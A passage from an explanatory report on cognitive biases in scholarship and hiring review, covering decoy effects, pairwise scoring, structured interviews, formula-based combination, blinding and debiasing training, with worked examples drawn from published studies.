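Students who saw one sales figure responded mostly to whether anyone had bought the book. Those who saw all four overestimated how much the difference between 80 and 240 copies would matter. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias. It arises when options differ in amount, and much less when they differ in kind, such as selling no copies or selling some.

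The bias can change choices too. Students in China chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65% chose the failure. Among students who were assigned one of the two, those who wrote about a success were much happier (2.4 against −0.7 on a scale from −4 to 4), and the size of the chocolate made no difference.

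Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. They replicated the poem result, but not the result for reading lists of pleasant or unpleasant words. The bias also seems to depend on how well people know the scale. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, ratings were almost identical in joint and separate evaluation. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to exaggerate the gap between an A and a B just because they see both. They are more likely to exaggerate differences in counts, such as volunteering hours, awards or publications.

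These experiments measured happiness, but reviewers could make a similar mistake when predicting who will finish a degree. If two applicants' essays are good in different ways, and one applicant has 240 hours of volunteering and the other 300, a reviewer may choose based on the hours because they are easier to compare. But comparing the applications doesn't show her whether 60 more hours predict anything. In Hsee's experiment, a larger number of KY programs was plausibly worth noticing. Whether comparison improves a judgement therefore depends partly on whether the facts it makes easier to see predict success.

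### A third applicant changes the choice

A shortlist can mislead a reviewer even if she would judge any two of its members sensibly. One way this happens is through a decoy, an option that is worse than one rival in at least one respect and better in none, but better than the other rival in at least one. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* explains that hardly anyone picks the decoy, so adding it should leave the choice between the other two unchanged, but it shifts people towards the first rival. Highhouse (1996) took the question from consumer research to a simulated hiring task in *Context-Dependent Selection*.

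Suppose Ana has better grades than Ben, and Ben has more leadership experience. The reviewer counts how many of the others each applicant beats on each criterion, rather than scoring on a fixed scale. She thinks leadership should count one and a half times as much as grades, so she multiplies the leadership count by 1.5. Cara then joins the shortlist.

| | Grades (out of 10) | Leadership (out of 10) | Rivals beaten, Ana and Ben only | Rivals beaten, with Cara | Weighted score on the fixed scale |
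|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 9 + 1.5 × 5 = 16.5 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 6 + 1.5 × 9 = 19.5 |
| Cara | 8 | 4 | – | 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 1 | 8 + 1.5 × 4 = 14 |

Ben wins when only he and Ana apply, but Ana wins when Cara is added, even though Ana's and Ben's applications and the reviewer's weights stay the same. Adding Cara helps Ana more because Ana beats Cara on both criteria, while Ben beats Cara on only one. In the last column, Ben leads with or without Cara because a score on a fixed scale doesn't depend on the other applicants. Real reviewers probably don't count like this, but anyone who relies on relative standing can reverse a ranking in the same way.

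*Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions* found an overall decoy effect in decisions made by groups, so using a committee doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. People can also use decoys deliberately. In *The decoy effect as a covert influence tactic*, participants who wanted other people to favour a particular candidate chose which of three inferior candidates to add to the shortlist, and they picked the effective decoy more often than chance. Whoever draws up a shortlist of three therefore has some influence over who wins, even without a vote.

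The decoy effect has limits. *Effects of two selection batteries on decoy effects in job-finalist choice* found that it depended on what people knew about the finalists from an earlier stage. Behavioral Scientist's *Want to Debias Hiring?* describes seven experiments in which a third candidate shifted people's preferences between a competent but cold candidate and a warmer, less able one, though only in certain circumstances. Experiments usually reduce candidates to a few ratings, which makes it obvious when one beats another outright. This is harder to see in real files. A pile of 200 also contains near-copies of almost every type of applicant, so the decoys partly offset each other. The risk is greatest in a final round of three or four candidates.

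### Scoring by pairs

A reviewer can't hold 200 files in view, but she can compare two at a time and let a formula combine the results. Some schools mark essays like this. Teachers see two essays, say which is better and go on to another pair. The formula is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each applicant a strength, s, and sets the chance that reviewers prefer applicant i to applicant j at

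s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Suppose reviewers compare each pair of applicants D, E and F 15 times. D beats E 10 times and F 12 times, and E beats F 10 times, so D has 22 wins, E has 15 and F has 8. The best-fitting strengths make each applicant's expected number of wins equal the actual number. Here they are 4, 2 and 1, which give D, for example, 15 × 4/6 + 15 × 4/5 = 22 expected wins. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

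The model also accounts for the strength of the opponents. A new applicant who wins half her comparisons with D gets a strength of 4, and one who wins half her comparisons with F gets a strength of 1.

With 200 applicants there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, but reviewers don't need all of them. Use the logarithm of s as the score. If p is an applicant's chance of winning a comparison, the squared standard error of her score is roughly 1 divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all her comparisons. Lopsided pairs add little to that sum, because everybody knew who would win. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, which means that an applicant one standard deviation above another wins 82% of the time. For random pairs, p(1 − p) then averages about 0.146, and with n comparisons per applicant,

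reliability ≈ 1.5² / (1.5² + 1 / (0.146 n)),

where reliability is the share of the variation in the final scores that comes from real differences between applicants, as the reviewers see them. Each comparison counts for two applicants, so the total is 100n. The last column assumes four minutes per comparison.

| Comparisons per applicant | Total comparisons | Reliability | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
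| 7 | 700 | 0.70 | 47 hours |
| 12 | 1,200 | 0.80 | 80 hours |
| 27 | 2,700 | 0.90 | 180 hours |

Scoring all 200 files once, at ten minutes each, would take 33 hours. The foundation could save time by comparing only the applicants near the cut-off, since 20 applicants make just 190 pairs.

Comparing pairs has advantages over scoring. A harsh marker and a lenient one can give the same answer to "which is better?", and the first applicants aren't disadvantaged while the reviewer works out what an 8 looks like. A decoy is also less likely to distort the choice when only two files are in view. Wang and Pananjady cite research in which asking for a ranking worked better than asking for scores, including in grading. They note that comparing pairs doesn't suit live performances, which judges can't watch again, but a reviewer can reopen a file.

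Critics of marking essays by comparing them in pairs reasonably object that teachers make a quick overall judgement, so they may favour length or fluency, and that students get no reasons for their results. The model assumes that a single strength score is enough to describe each applicant. If reviewers prefer D to E, E to F and F to D because each pair draws attention to a different quality, the model can only score the three as equal. A ranking also can't show whether any applicant deserves funding. To check this, a foundation could add a few applications from earlier years to the pool, including some that clearly deserved an 8, and see where they rank.

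Software can save work by pairing applicants who look evenly matched, but this can make the results seem more reliable than they are. An applicant who wins her first comparisons by luck then meets other early winners, and each further win counts for more because the software has rated her opponents as strong. Even if all the applicants were equally good, the software could spread them out into a convincing ranking. Pairing at random avoids this but takes more comparisons.

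Reliability also measures only whether reviewers agree, so it can be high when they share a bias. Suppose that, given two equally good applicants, reviewers choose the one who led a student society two times out of three. The model will rate the leader twice as strong as the other applicant, which adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the leader's score, or nearly half a standard deviation. Doubling the number of comparisons would halve the random part of the squared error but would not reduce this bias.

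### What a comparison cancels

Comparing two applicants at the same sitting corrects for differences in harshness between reviewers or between days, and for drift within a long pile, because the reviewer's severity affects both applicants alike and doesn't change which one she prefers. It doesn't automatically correct a preference for one kind of applicant. A bias towards society leaders, for example, cancels only if both applicants are leaders or neither is.

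Comparison can still shrink such a preference when it makes good evidence easier to use, as it seems to have done for Bohnet's employers. Their situation was favourable because each candidate had a single score that predicted performance in the second round, one candidate's score was higher, and the employers earned more if they chose well. A reviewer comparing two references has no such score. If she already thinks that leaders make good scholars, seeing a leader beside a non-leader may draw her attention to that difference.

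The choice of files matters as much as the comparison itself. If a biased first reader rejected most applicants from one region, carefully comparing the remaining applicants can't correct those rejections. It may hide the problem, because each decision in the final round will look well argued. Comparing every file from memory at the end is also unreliable, because some applicants are easier to recall than others. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing small sets with the files open, especially if they work through one criterion at a time and draw the sets at random from the whole pool.

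Comparing applications side by side helps least with the applicants reviewers find hardest to judge. When two applications near the cut-off are equally strong in everything that predicts success, the reviewer will still find some difference between them and may base her decision on it. She can reduce this risk a little by asking whether she would have called that difference important before she opened either file.

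## What does structured information do for a reviewer?

A reviewer comparing two files side by side still decides which facts to notice and how much each should count. Structured review settles those choices before she opens the first file. Every applicant gets the same questions, criteria and rating scale, and she scores each criterion before making an overall judgement. Organisations often add rules, such as hiding names or combining scores with a formula. Each part of the process should block a different bias.

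| Piece of structure | Bias it should mainly block | How |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for everyone | Confirmation | An interviewer can't choose questions that suit her hunch |
| A written description of each rating level | Anchoring | A 7 has a fixed meaning, so an earlier number has less influence on it |
| Each criterion scored before any overall view | Confirmation and anchoring | She has no overall mark for the later scores to fit |
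| One criterion scored for all applicants before the next | Confirmation | By the time she reads an applicant's essay, her opinion of that person's grades has faded |
| Irrelevant details hidden | Confirmation and availability | A school's name can't raise her expectations or remind her of a past scholar |
| Scores combined by formula | Availability | A memorable detail counts only as much as the foundation decided it should |

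Researchers have studied interviews and formulas far more than the other pieces.

### Interviewers who ask whatever they like

In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews, in which interviewers asked whatever they liked. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, the 50 had done about as well as the students the school had originally chosen.

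Dana and colleagues tested whether an interview can make a prediction worse. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's average grade for one semester. The interviewers also saw the student's average from earlier semesters, and the experimenters told them that this was the best statistical predictor. Most of them then predicted the average of a second student without an interview. The predictions made after an interview correlated 0.31 with the actual grades, and those made without one correlated 0.61. Repeating the earlier average would have reached 0.65.

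In one version of the experiment, the interviewees secretly gave meaningless answers to the second half of the questions. They said yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. These interviews went as smoothly as the others. Interviewers rated how much valuable information they had gained at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 when interviewees answered the same kind of yes-or-no questions truthfully. In a later experiment, people preferred a random interview to no interview at all.

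Dana and colleagues explain the first result by dilution, meaning that irrelevant information makes people rely less on good information. They explain the second by people's ability to make sense of almost anything. For example, one job candidate thought she had arrived five minutes early, but by the panel's schedule she was 25 minutes late. Nobody asked her about it, and one interviewer later praised how composed she had been after arriving so late.

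The evidence that interviewers can be satisfied with meaningless answers is stronger than the evidence that interviews do harm. The first experiment covered only five interviewees and seven semester averages, so one student with an unusual semester could shift the correlations a lot. In a second experiment, interviews made almost no difference to accuracy. A scholarship reviewer who already has good data on applicants' grades and test scores should still be wary of adding an informal chat, since she will probably find it informative whether or not it is.

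### How much structure adds to an interview

In a widely cited 1998 meta-analysis, Schmidt and Hunter estimated the average validity of structured interviews, meaning the correlation between interview scores and job performance, at 0.51, compared with 0.38 for unstructured interviews. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues revised these figures to 0.42 and 0.19 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), and found that structured interviews had higher validity than every other method. With a validity of 0.42, the higher-rated of two random candidates is the better performer about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for a validity of 0.19.

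The revision depends on how researchers correct for missing data. They can measure job performance only for people who were hired. If the employer chose those people by interview, they all interviewed fairly well, and this narrow range of scores makes the correlation between interview scores and performance look weaker than it is. Researchers therefore scale the correlation up, by an amount that depends on how much more the applicants' scores varied than those of the people hired. They can measure that difference only in studies that tested applicants. But about 80% of studies tested existing staff, whom the employer had usually chosen some other way, and earlier meta-analyses applied the correction from the applicant studies to these studies too.

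Suppose an employer hires the better half of its applicants on interview scores alone. The scores of those hired then vary only 60% as much as the scores of all applicants, so correcting for the narrower range multiplies the observed correlation by about 1 / 0.60 = 1.67. If the employer instead hired on a measure that correlates 0.5 with interview scores, the scores of those hired would usually vary at least 90% as much, and the multiplier would be at most about 1.1. An observed correlation of 0.25 would become 0.42 in the first case and at most 0.28 in the second.

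Oh, Le and Roth objected that hiring can also substantially narrow the range of scores in studies of existing staff. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, agree that this can happen, but only if the old and new selection methods correlate above 0.70 and the employer hires at most one applicant in ten, which they consider implausible for the average study. Another critic argued that making no correction for this narrowing is itself a subjective choice that lowers the estimates. The dispute matters most for tests of cognitive ability, whose estimated validity fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews have higher estimated validity than unstructured ones under either set of figures.

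The validity of structured interviews also varies widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. A structured interview near the bottom of that range predicts no better than the average unstructured one. Sackett and colleagues suggest that differences in design quality, jobs and how employers measure performance may all contribute. One commentary, *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), notes that an interview is a method of measurement, not a quality of the candidate. Asking everyone the same questions won't help if the questions are irrelevant to the job.

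The figures measure how well interviews predict job performance, so they may not apply to scholarship applicants. Sackett and colleagues say they can't tell whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates, whom interviewers can't ask about past jobs. The comparison also can't show which part of the structure matters, because a structured interview usually combines several.

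### One criterion at a time

A reviewer who scores a whole file before opening the next can let a brilliant essay improve her view of the references. If she scores everyone's essays first and then everyone's references, she reads a couple of hundred essays between those two judgements. This works well when each criterion has its own part of the file, but less well when she has to search all 200 files again for signs of leadership.

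Scoring one criterion per pass could also reduce contrast effects if the reviewer shuffles the files before each pass. When a reviewer scores all six criteria at once, an outstanding previous applicant can lower all six scores. With a new order for each criterion, an applicant's six scores usually follow six different applicants. If the contrast errors are then independent and equally large, the error in the average score is 1/√6, or about 41%, of the error on a single criterion. But nobody seems to have tested this on real applications, and scoring one quality at a time might strengthen the contrast effect on that quality.

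Separate scores are most useful when they carry separate information. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives a formula that shows how much this matters. If there are M criteria on the same scale, each with validity v, and any two of them correlate at r, the validity of their average is

M × v / √(M + M(M − 1) × r).

Suppose a reviewer scores six criteria, each with a validity of 0.25, and any two correlate at 0.2. The average then has a validity of 1.5 / √12 = 0.43. If a halo effect raises the correlation between criteria to 0.7 without changing their individual validities, the average's validity falls to 1.5 / √27 = 0.29, only slightly better than the 0.25 from scoring one criterion.

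A foundation with several reviewers can reduce this problem by giving each of them different criteria. If one person scores every essay and another scores every reference, an impression from the essay can't affect the reference score. Differences in severity between reviewers also matter less, because the same person scores every applicant on a given criterion. But each criterion then depends on one person's judgement, and Boudreau concludes that reviewers' identity and expertise are the main influence on evaluations. Having two people score each criterion would be safer but would double the work.

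### Adding up the scores

Once a reviewer has separate scores, she can weigh them in her head or use a fixed formula to turn them into a decision, which is called mechanical combination. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pools 25 samples from 17 studies that compared the two methods. In every comparison the experts had at least as much information as the formula, and in many cases more. The table gives each method's average correlation with each outcome.

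| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The near tie in the last row depends on one sample of 38 students, in which faculty ratings predicted better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54). Without that sample, the average for overall judgement falls to about 0.38, while the formula's stays at 0.47. However, some formulas had an advantage because researchers had fitted the weights to the same data they were predicting. With Kuncel and colleagues' strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse for any.

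People lose accuracy mostly by being inconsistent. A reviewer may count the essay heavily for one applicant and the grades heavily for the next without a good reason. In one study, 80 graduate students predicted other students' grades. Researchers worked out the average weight each judge gave to each piece of information, then applied those weights consistently. According to Dawes, each judge's formula predicted better than the judge did.

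The weights themselves matter surprisingly little, as these four studies in his paper show.

| What judges predicted | Judges | Formula with each judge's own weights | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
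| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, as long as every weight had the right sign, and equal weights did better than both. In three of the four rows, equal weights also beat weights that researchers had fitted to data, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns when there are few cases. Dawes suggests having 15 to 20 past cases for each criterion before trusting fitted weights. A foundation with six criteria would need about 100 scholars with known outcomes, and equal weights are a sensible choice until it has them.

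The last row looks most relevant to scholarships, but the committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students, with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.56. The Oregon committee and the Illinois judges are also among Kuncel's 25 samples, so the two tables share some evidence.

Equal weighting works only after the scores are on a common scale. Dawes mentions two applicants to graduate school, one with 750 on the entrance test and a grade average of 3.3, and one with 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants have test scores roughly between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. From these ranges, we might assume averages of 650 and 3.5, with standard deviations of 75 and 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the standardised scores.

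| | Test | Grades | Raw total | Standardised test | Standardised grades | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 750 | 3.3 | 753.3 | +1.33 | −0.80 | +0.53 |
| Second applicant | 680 | 3.7 | 683.7 | +0.40 | +0.80 | +1.20 |

The grades hardly affect the raw total, so the first applicant leads. Once the grades and test scores are standardised, the second is well ahead, and the first would lead only if the test counted more than 1.7 times as much as the grades. So weights can still decide a close case, even though they barely change how well a formula predicts across the whole pool. A foundation should take the averages and standard deviations from the whole pool or from earlier years, so that the comparison doesn't depend on who else is on the shortlist.

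Formulas still depend on people to decide what to look for and record it. In a study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, who all later died. The doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. The doctors knew what to look for but were poor at combining what they found. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) also conclude that formulas match or beat overall judgement, and note that selectors seldom use them.

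### Facts that no formula includes

A formula can't account for a decisive fact that nobody put on the form. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula's prediction that someone will go out tonight should be disregarded if that person has just broken a leg. A scholarship reviewer might similarly discover a forged reference in an application with excellent scores.

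Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting decisive facts that a formula leaves out, they would predict better than formulas, and they generally don't. Dana and colleagues point out that this argument treats all mistakes as equal, while an organisation may care much more about a few serious ones. Suppose 4 of 200 files contain a decisive fact, and the reviewer finds all four. If she also wrongly thinks she has found one in 5% of the other 196 files, she will overrule the formula about ten times without good reason. Letting her overrule it is still worthwhile if missing a real case is at least two and a half times as bad as making a needless exception.

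A foundation can improve these odds by listing in advance which facts justify an exception and having a second person confirm each one. Without a list, people find exceptions easily. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, even though it had outperformed clinicians at the same task. People notice a formula's silly mistakes more readily than their own, which look reasonable to them at the time.

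### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony set out a way to use structure without giving up the final judgement in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Their Mediating Assessments Protocol was written for business decisions such as acquisitions, which they compare to job candidates. It has three rules:

1. Choose a handful of key attributes before looking at the case.
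2. Score each attribute separately, using only the facts that bear on it.
3. Discuss the overall decision only after everyone can see the full set of scores, unless a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud turns up first.

Kahneman explained the protocol's purpose to The Washington Post as "basically to delay intuition", according to an article in the NZ Herald.

The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli army in 1956. He replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores on six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall rating had. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

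The army result and the wider evidence on structured interviews both support scoring attributes first and delaying the overall impression. There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of the whole protocol. The article describes a venture capital firm that adopted it, where members felt that it saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments. That is weak evidence, because people who have put effort into a new procedure tend to like it, and the article's authors expected that measuring its effects would take years.

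The protocol recommends against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because intuition may catch interactions between the attributes. This advice conflicts with the evidence on formulas. Kuncel and colleagues' experts also had a full set of information, and they lost accuracy when they weighed it up themselves. A foundation could follow the army example more closely by asking reviewers for an intuitive score at the end and adding it to the formula as one more criterion. The reviewer's overall impression would then count without overruling everything else.

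The venture capital firm also replaced vague grades with comparisons to known cases. Instead of asking whether a founder was "an A", its committee asked whether her technical skills were in the same league as those of six named founders it considered the best. A scholarship foundation could do this by keeping a few past essays on file for each rating level, so that reviewers don't have to rely on memory. Reviewers would then have a standard that doesn't change with the last applicant they read, although the protocol's evidence doesn't show how well this works.

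### Hiding who the applicant is

Removing names is the easiest way to keep a reviewer from forming an expectation about the applicant. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) reports a trial in which a medical journal sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, with the authors' names and institutions removed from one randomly chosen copy. Reviews of the anonymous copies were slightly higher in quality, averaging 3.5 out of 5 against 3.1. Hiding the authors' identity worked for 73% of reviewers. The trial measured the quality of the reviews, so it can't show whether the verdicts were fairer.

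In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues studied scores at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Applications from Black scientists get worse scores there on average than those from White scientists. The researchers had new reviewers score 1,200 old applications, 400 of them from Black scientists, with or without information that identified the applicant.

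Redaction halved the gap between the two groups by making White applicants' scores worse, while Black applicants' scores hardly changed. This suggests that reviewers gave many White applicants extra credit for who they were, rather than penalising Black applicants. The extra credit may not have been a response to race, because redaction also removed the biographical sketch, which describes an applicant's training and record, and White applicants may on average have had more prestigious ones. Since the NIH asked reviewers to judge the investigator as well as the project, some of the credit may have been legitimate. Without an independent measure of merit, the experiment can't show which scores were more accurate.

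The experiment also differed from real NIH review. Reviewers didn't meet to discuss the applications, and five of the nine officers who chose the reviewers had never done that job before. Redaction reduced the share of Black applicants whose race reviewers guessed correctly from 59% to 30%, but reviewers still correctly identified some of the scientists.

The NIH has since changed its review form rather than removing names. Under a simplified framework for most research grants, which applies to applications due from late January 2025, reviewers no longer score five separate criteria. They give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They don't score the investigators' expertise or the institution's resources, but record whether these are sufficient for the project and, if not, explain what is missing. Part of the aim is to reduce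 the influence of reputation.

Capping the rating at "sufficient" should limit how much a famous laboratory can gain. But reviewers still see the names and give an overall score that isn't calculated from the others, so reputation can still affect it. The framework's effect will be hard to measure because the NIH switched all the applications the framework covers on the same date and kept no randomly chosen group on the old form. Other changes in that period could also explain any change in scores.

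The hard part of hiding information from scholarship reviewers is deciding what to hide. They don't need an applicant's name or photograph. The school's name can trigger a stereotype, but it can also show that an applicant did well with few advantages. A foundation could have staff replace the school's name with one piece of information, such as how the applicant's grades compare with those of classmates.

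### Filling in the form backwards

A structured form can't make a reviewer score the criteria before she decides. Suppose applicants need 48 out of 60 points across six criteria. A reviewer likes someone whose honest scores add up to 46, so she raises two of them by a point. The form now appears to justify a decision she had already made, and the record looks more rigorous than if she had openly admitted to liking the applicant.

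If reviewers often adjust scores to reach the cut-off, totals of 48 will be unusually common, and 46 and 47 unusually rare. The Catalan exam boards described earlier gave candidates exactly the pass mark more often than any other result. A foundation can make such adjustments harder by hiding the cut-off and the running total from reviewers, and by asking for a line of evidence from the file beside each score. Giving each criterion to a different reviewer works better still, since nobody then controls the total.

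Contrast effects can also persist in structured interviews. The consulting company's interviews were structured, yet they showed the strongest influence of the previous candidate in the German data. Fixed questions give each candidate the same opportunity, but the interviewer still has to decide whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 3, and the previous candidate's answer is a convenient comparison. The Keele examiners, who had scoring practice and written prompts, showed no contrast effect, although the contrast they faced was also milder. Describing what a 2 and a 3 look like, with examples reviewers can reread during the day, is therefore a more promising defence against contrast effects than adding questions.

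## Do warnings, training, reordering and extra reviewers reduce the errors?

When structure isn't enough, an organisation can try to change how its reviewers think by warning or training them. It can also change the order of the files, the number of readers or the way it combines the scores.

### Warning reviewers

In January 2023, halfway through an admission season, the German study-grant foundation gave the people who run its workshops new guidelines for briefing interviewers. The guidelines explained the contrast effect, summarised what Radbruch and Schiprowski had found in the foundation's own data and suggested ways to counteract the effect. The foundation changed nothing else in the process.

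Earlier that season, a yes for one candidate had lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by 5.4 percentage points. After the new briefing, the drop was 8.1 points. That increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign in the data that the briefing helped.

Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that their estimates rule out a reduction of half or more. Their simplest comparison supports this, since its 95% interval extends only to a reduction of 2.4 points out of 5.4. A second comparison uses earlier years to account for ordinary differences between the two halves of a season. It is noisier, and its interval extends to a reduction of about four-fifths. A moderate benefit therefore remains possible. The foundation also kept the change low-key to save time, so the result is weak evidence about more intensive warnings.

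A warning may fail because it doesn't tell the interviewer how much to adjust her scores. If she has just seen an excellent candidate and wants to give the next one a 7, she knows that the 7 may be too low, but not whether it is off by a tenth of a point or a whole point.

### Considering the opposite

A more specific instruction seems to work better against confirmation bias. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on this. In the first, students with firm views on the death penalty read studies that supported and opposed it. People usually find the study they agree with more convincing. The experimenters asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The second experiment used the task in which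 people choose questions to find out whether a stranger is an extravert.

Across two experiments with 150 people in total, Lord and colleagues found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) suggests that people who want to be fair mainly lack the imagination to see how else things might be. To follow the instruction with the applicant who "ran a project", a reviewer could ask herself how she would have read that line after a poor first page.

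Telling people to consider the opposite may also reduce anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts anchored less on a number after listing arguments against it. A later experiment, in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, gave weaker results. People rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor, and considering the opposite lowered two of their scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but made no clear difference to two others. The paper reports the two reductions as significant, but they are significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a change in the expected direction alone.

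It isn't clear why considering the opposite works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of this research, describes one possibility, which is that people who think of a second answer settle on something between the two. Another is that thinking of alternatives makes them less certain, so they choose something near the middle. Either would be a problem for a reviewer, because her scores could become more moderate even when the file contains no evidence she had missed. An applicant who deserves a 9 may then get an 8, and one who deserves an 8 may miss the cut-off. A foundation could check for this by trying the instruction on past files that clearly deserved a very high or a very low score.

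### Training

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single session could teach people to avoid such biases. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and suggested strategies, but only the game gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and a second covered anchoring and two more. The table shows how far bias fell from its level before training, in standard deviations.

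| Bias | Training | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Confirmation bias | Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | Game | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Anchoring | Video | 0.80 | 0.66 |

In the first experiment, people who watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases straight afterwards, while people who played the game showed less bias. Knowing about a bias and avoiding it are evidently different skills, which may help explain why the foundation's briefing made no visible difference.

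Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the drop in bias could come from taking a similar test again. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe another study in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than just after it. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the anchoring results, because the questions meant to measure anchoring were barely correlated with one another. The confirmation bias result is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to play the game or watch the video, and the game reduced bias more.

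*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether people use the training when nobody reminds them of it, which questionnaires don't show. Business students at HEC Paris played the detective game. Later, in an ordinary class, they decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure, without knowing that the case was connected to the game. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Racing looked attractive at first, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

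Of the 182 students who had already played the training game, 58.8% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The 95% interval for that 13-point gap is about 2 to 25 points. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that training made the worse choice 29% less likely. The journal's current version gives 19%, which matches the two percentages above.

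Students picked their own training sessions, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of careful thinking, although the game could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues also compared only the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the class, who should have been more alike. The gap was larger among them, at 48.0% against 72.7%, so early sign-ups probably don't explain the result.

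Korteling and colleagues doubt that the training helps in a wide range of situations. They searched for studies of whether debiasing lasts or carries over to new situations and found only 12 good enough to include. The study of this training was the only one of the 12 that tested real behaviour in a new setting. Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students learned a "trick" of looking for evidence against a hypothesis when given one to test. That would help an interviewer who chooses her own questions, but a reviewer reading a fixed file needs to interpret evidence fairly rather than search for it. The students' written reasons are mildly encouraging on this point, because trained students gave fewer arguments in favour of racing.

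Professionals can benefit too, at least in the short term. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session to risk analysts who advise a European government and to master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, but the analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions and the students to at least 45%. The study had no untrained group either, and it tested people only around the session. How biased people thought they were was unrelated to how biased their answers were, so a foundation can't rely on reviewers to say whether they need training.

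Longer courses may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports that a college class reduced several biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and that the effect lasted at least 16 months. None of these studies tried to reduce contrast effects. Korteling and colleagues describe a game and slideshow that reduced several other errors but not the gambler's fallacy. Changing the order of the files is a more direct way to address errors that come from their order.

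### Changing the order

Similar neighbours produced the most contrast in the German interviews, so Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated an order that separates similar candidates. Their program starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adds whoever is least similar to the last one, relative to the one before. This cut the average autocorrelation by about 40%. Judging similarity by sex alone cut it by about 20%, and a random reshuffle left it unchanged.

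The simulation combined the measured effect for each degree of similarity with the number of pairs with that similarity in the new order. Nobody conducted interviews in that order, and interviewers might behave differently if they noticed the pattern.

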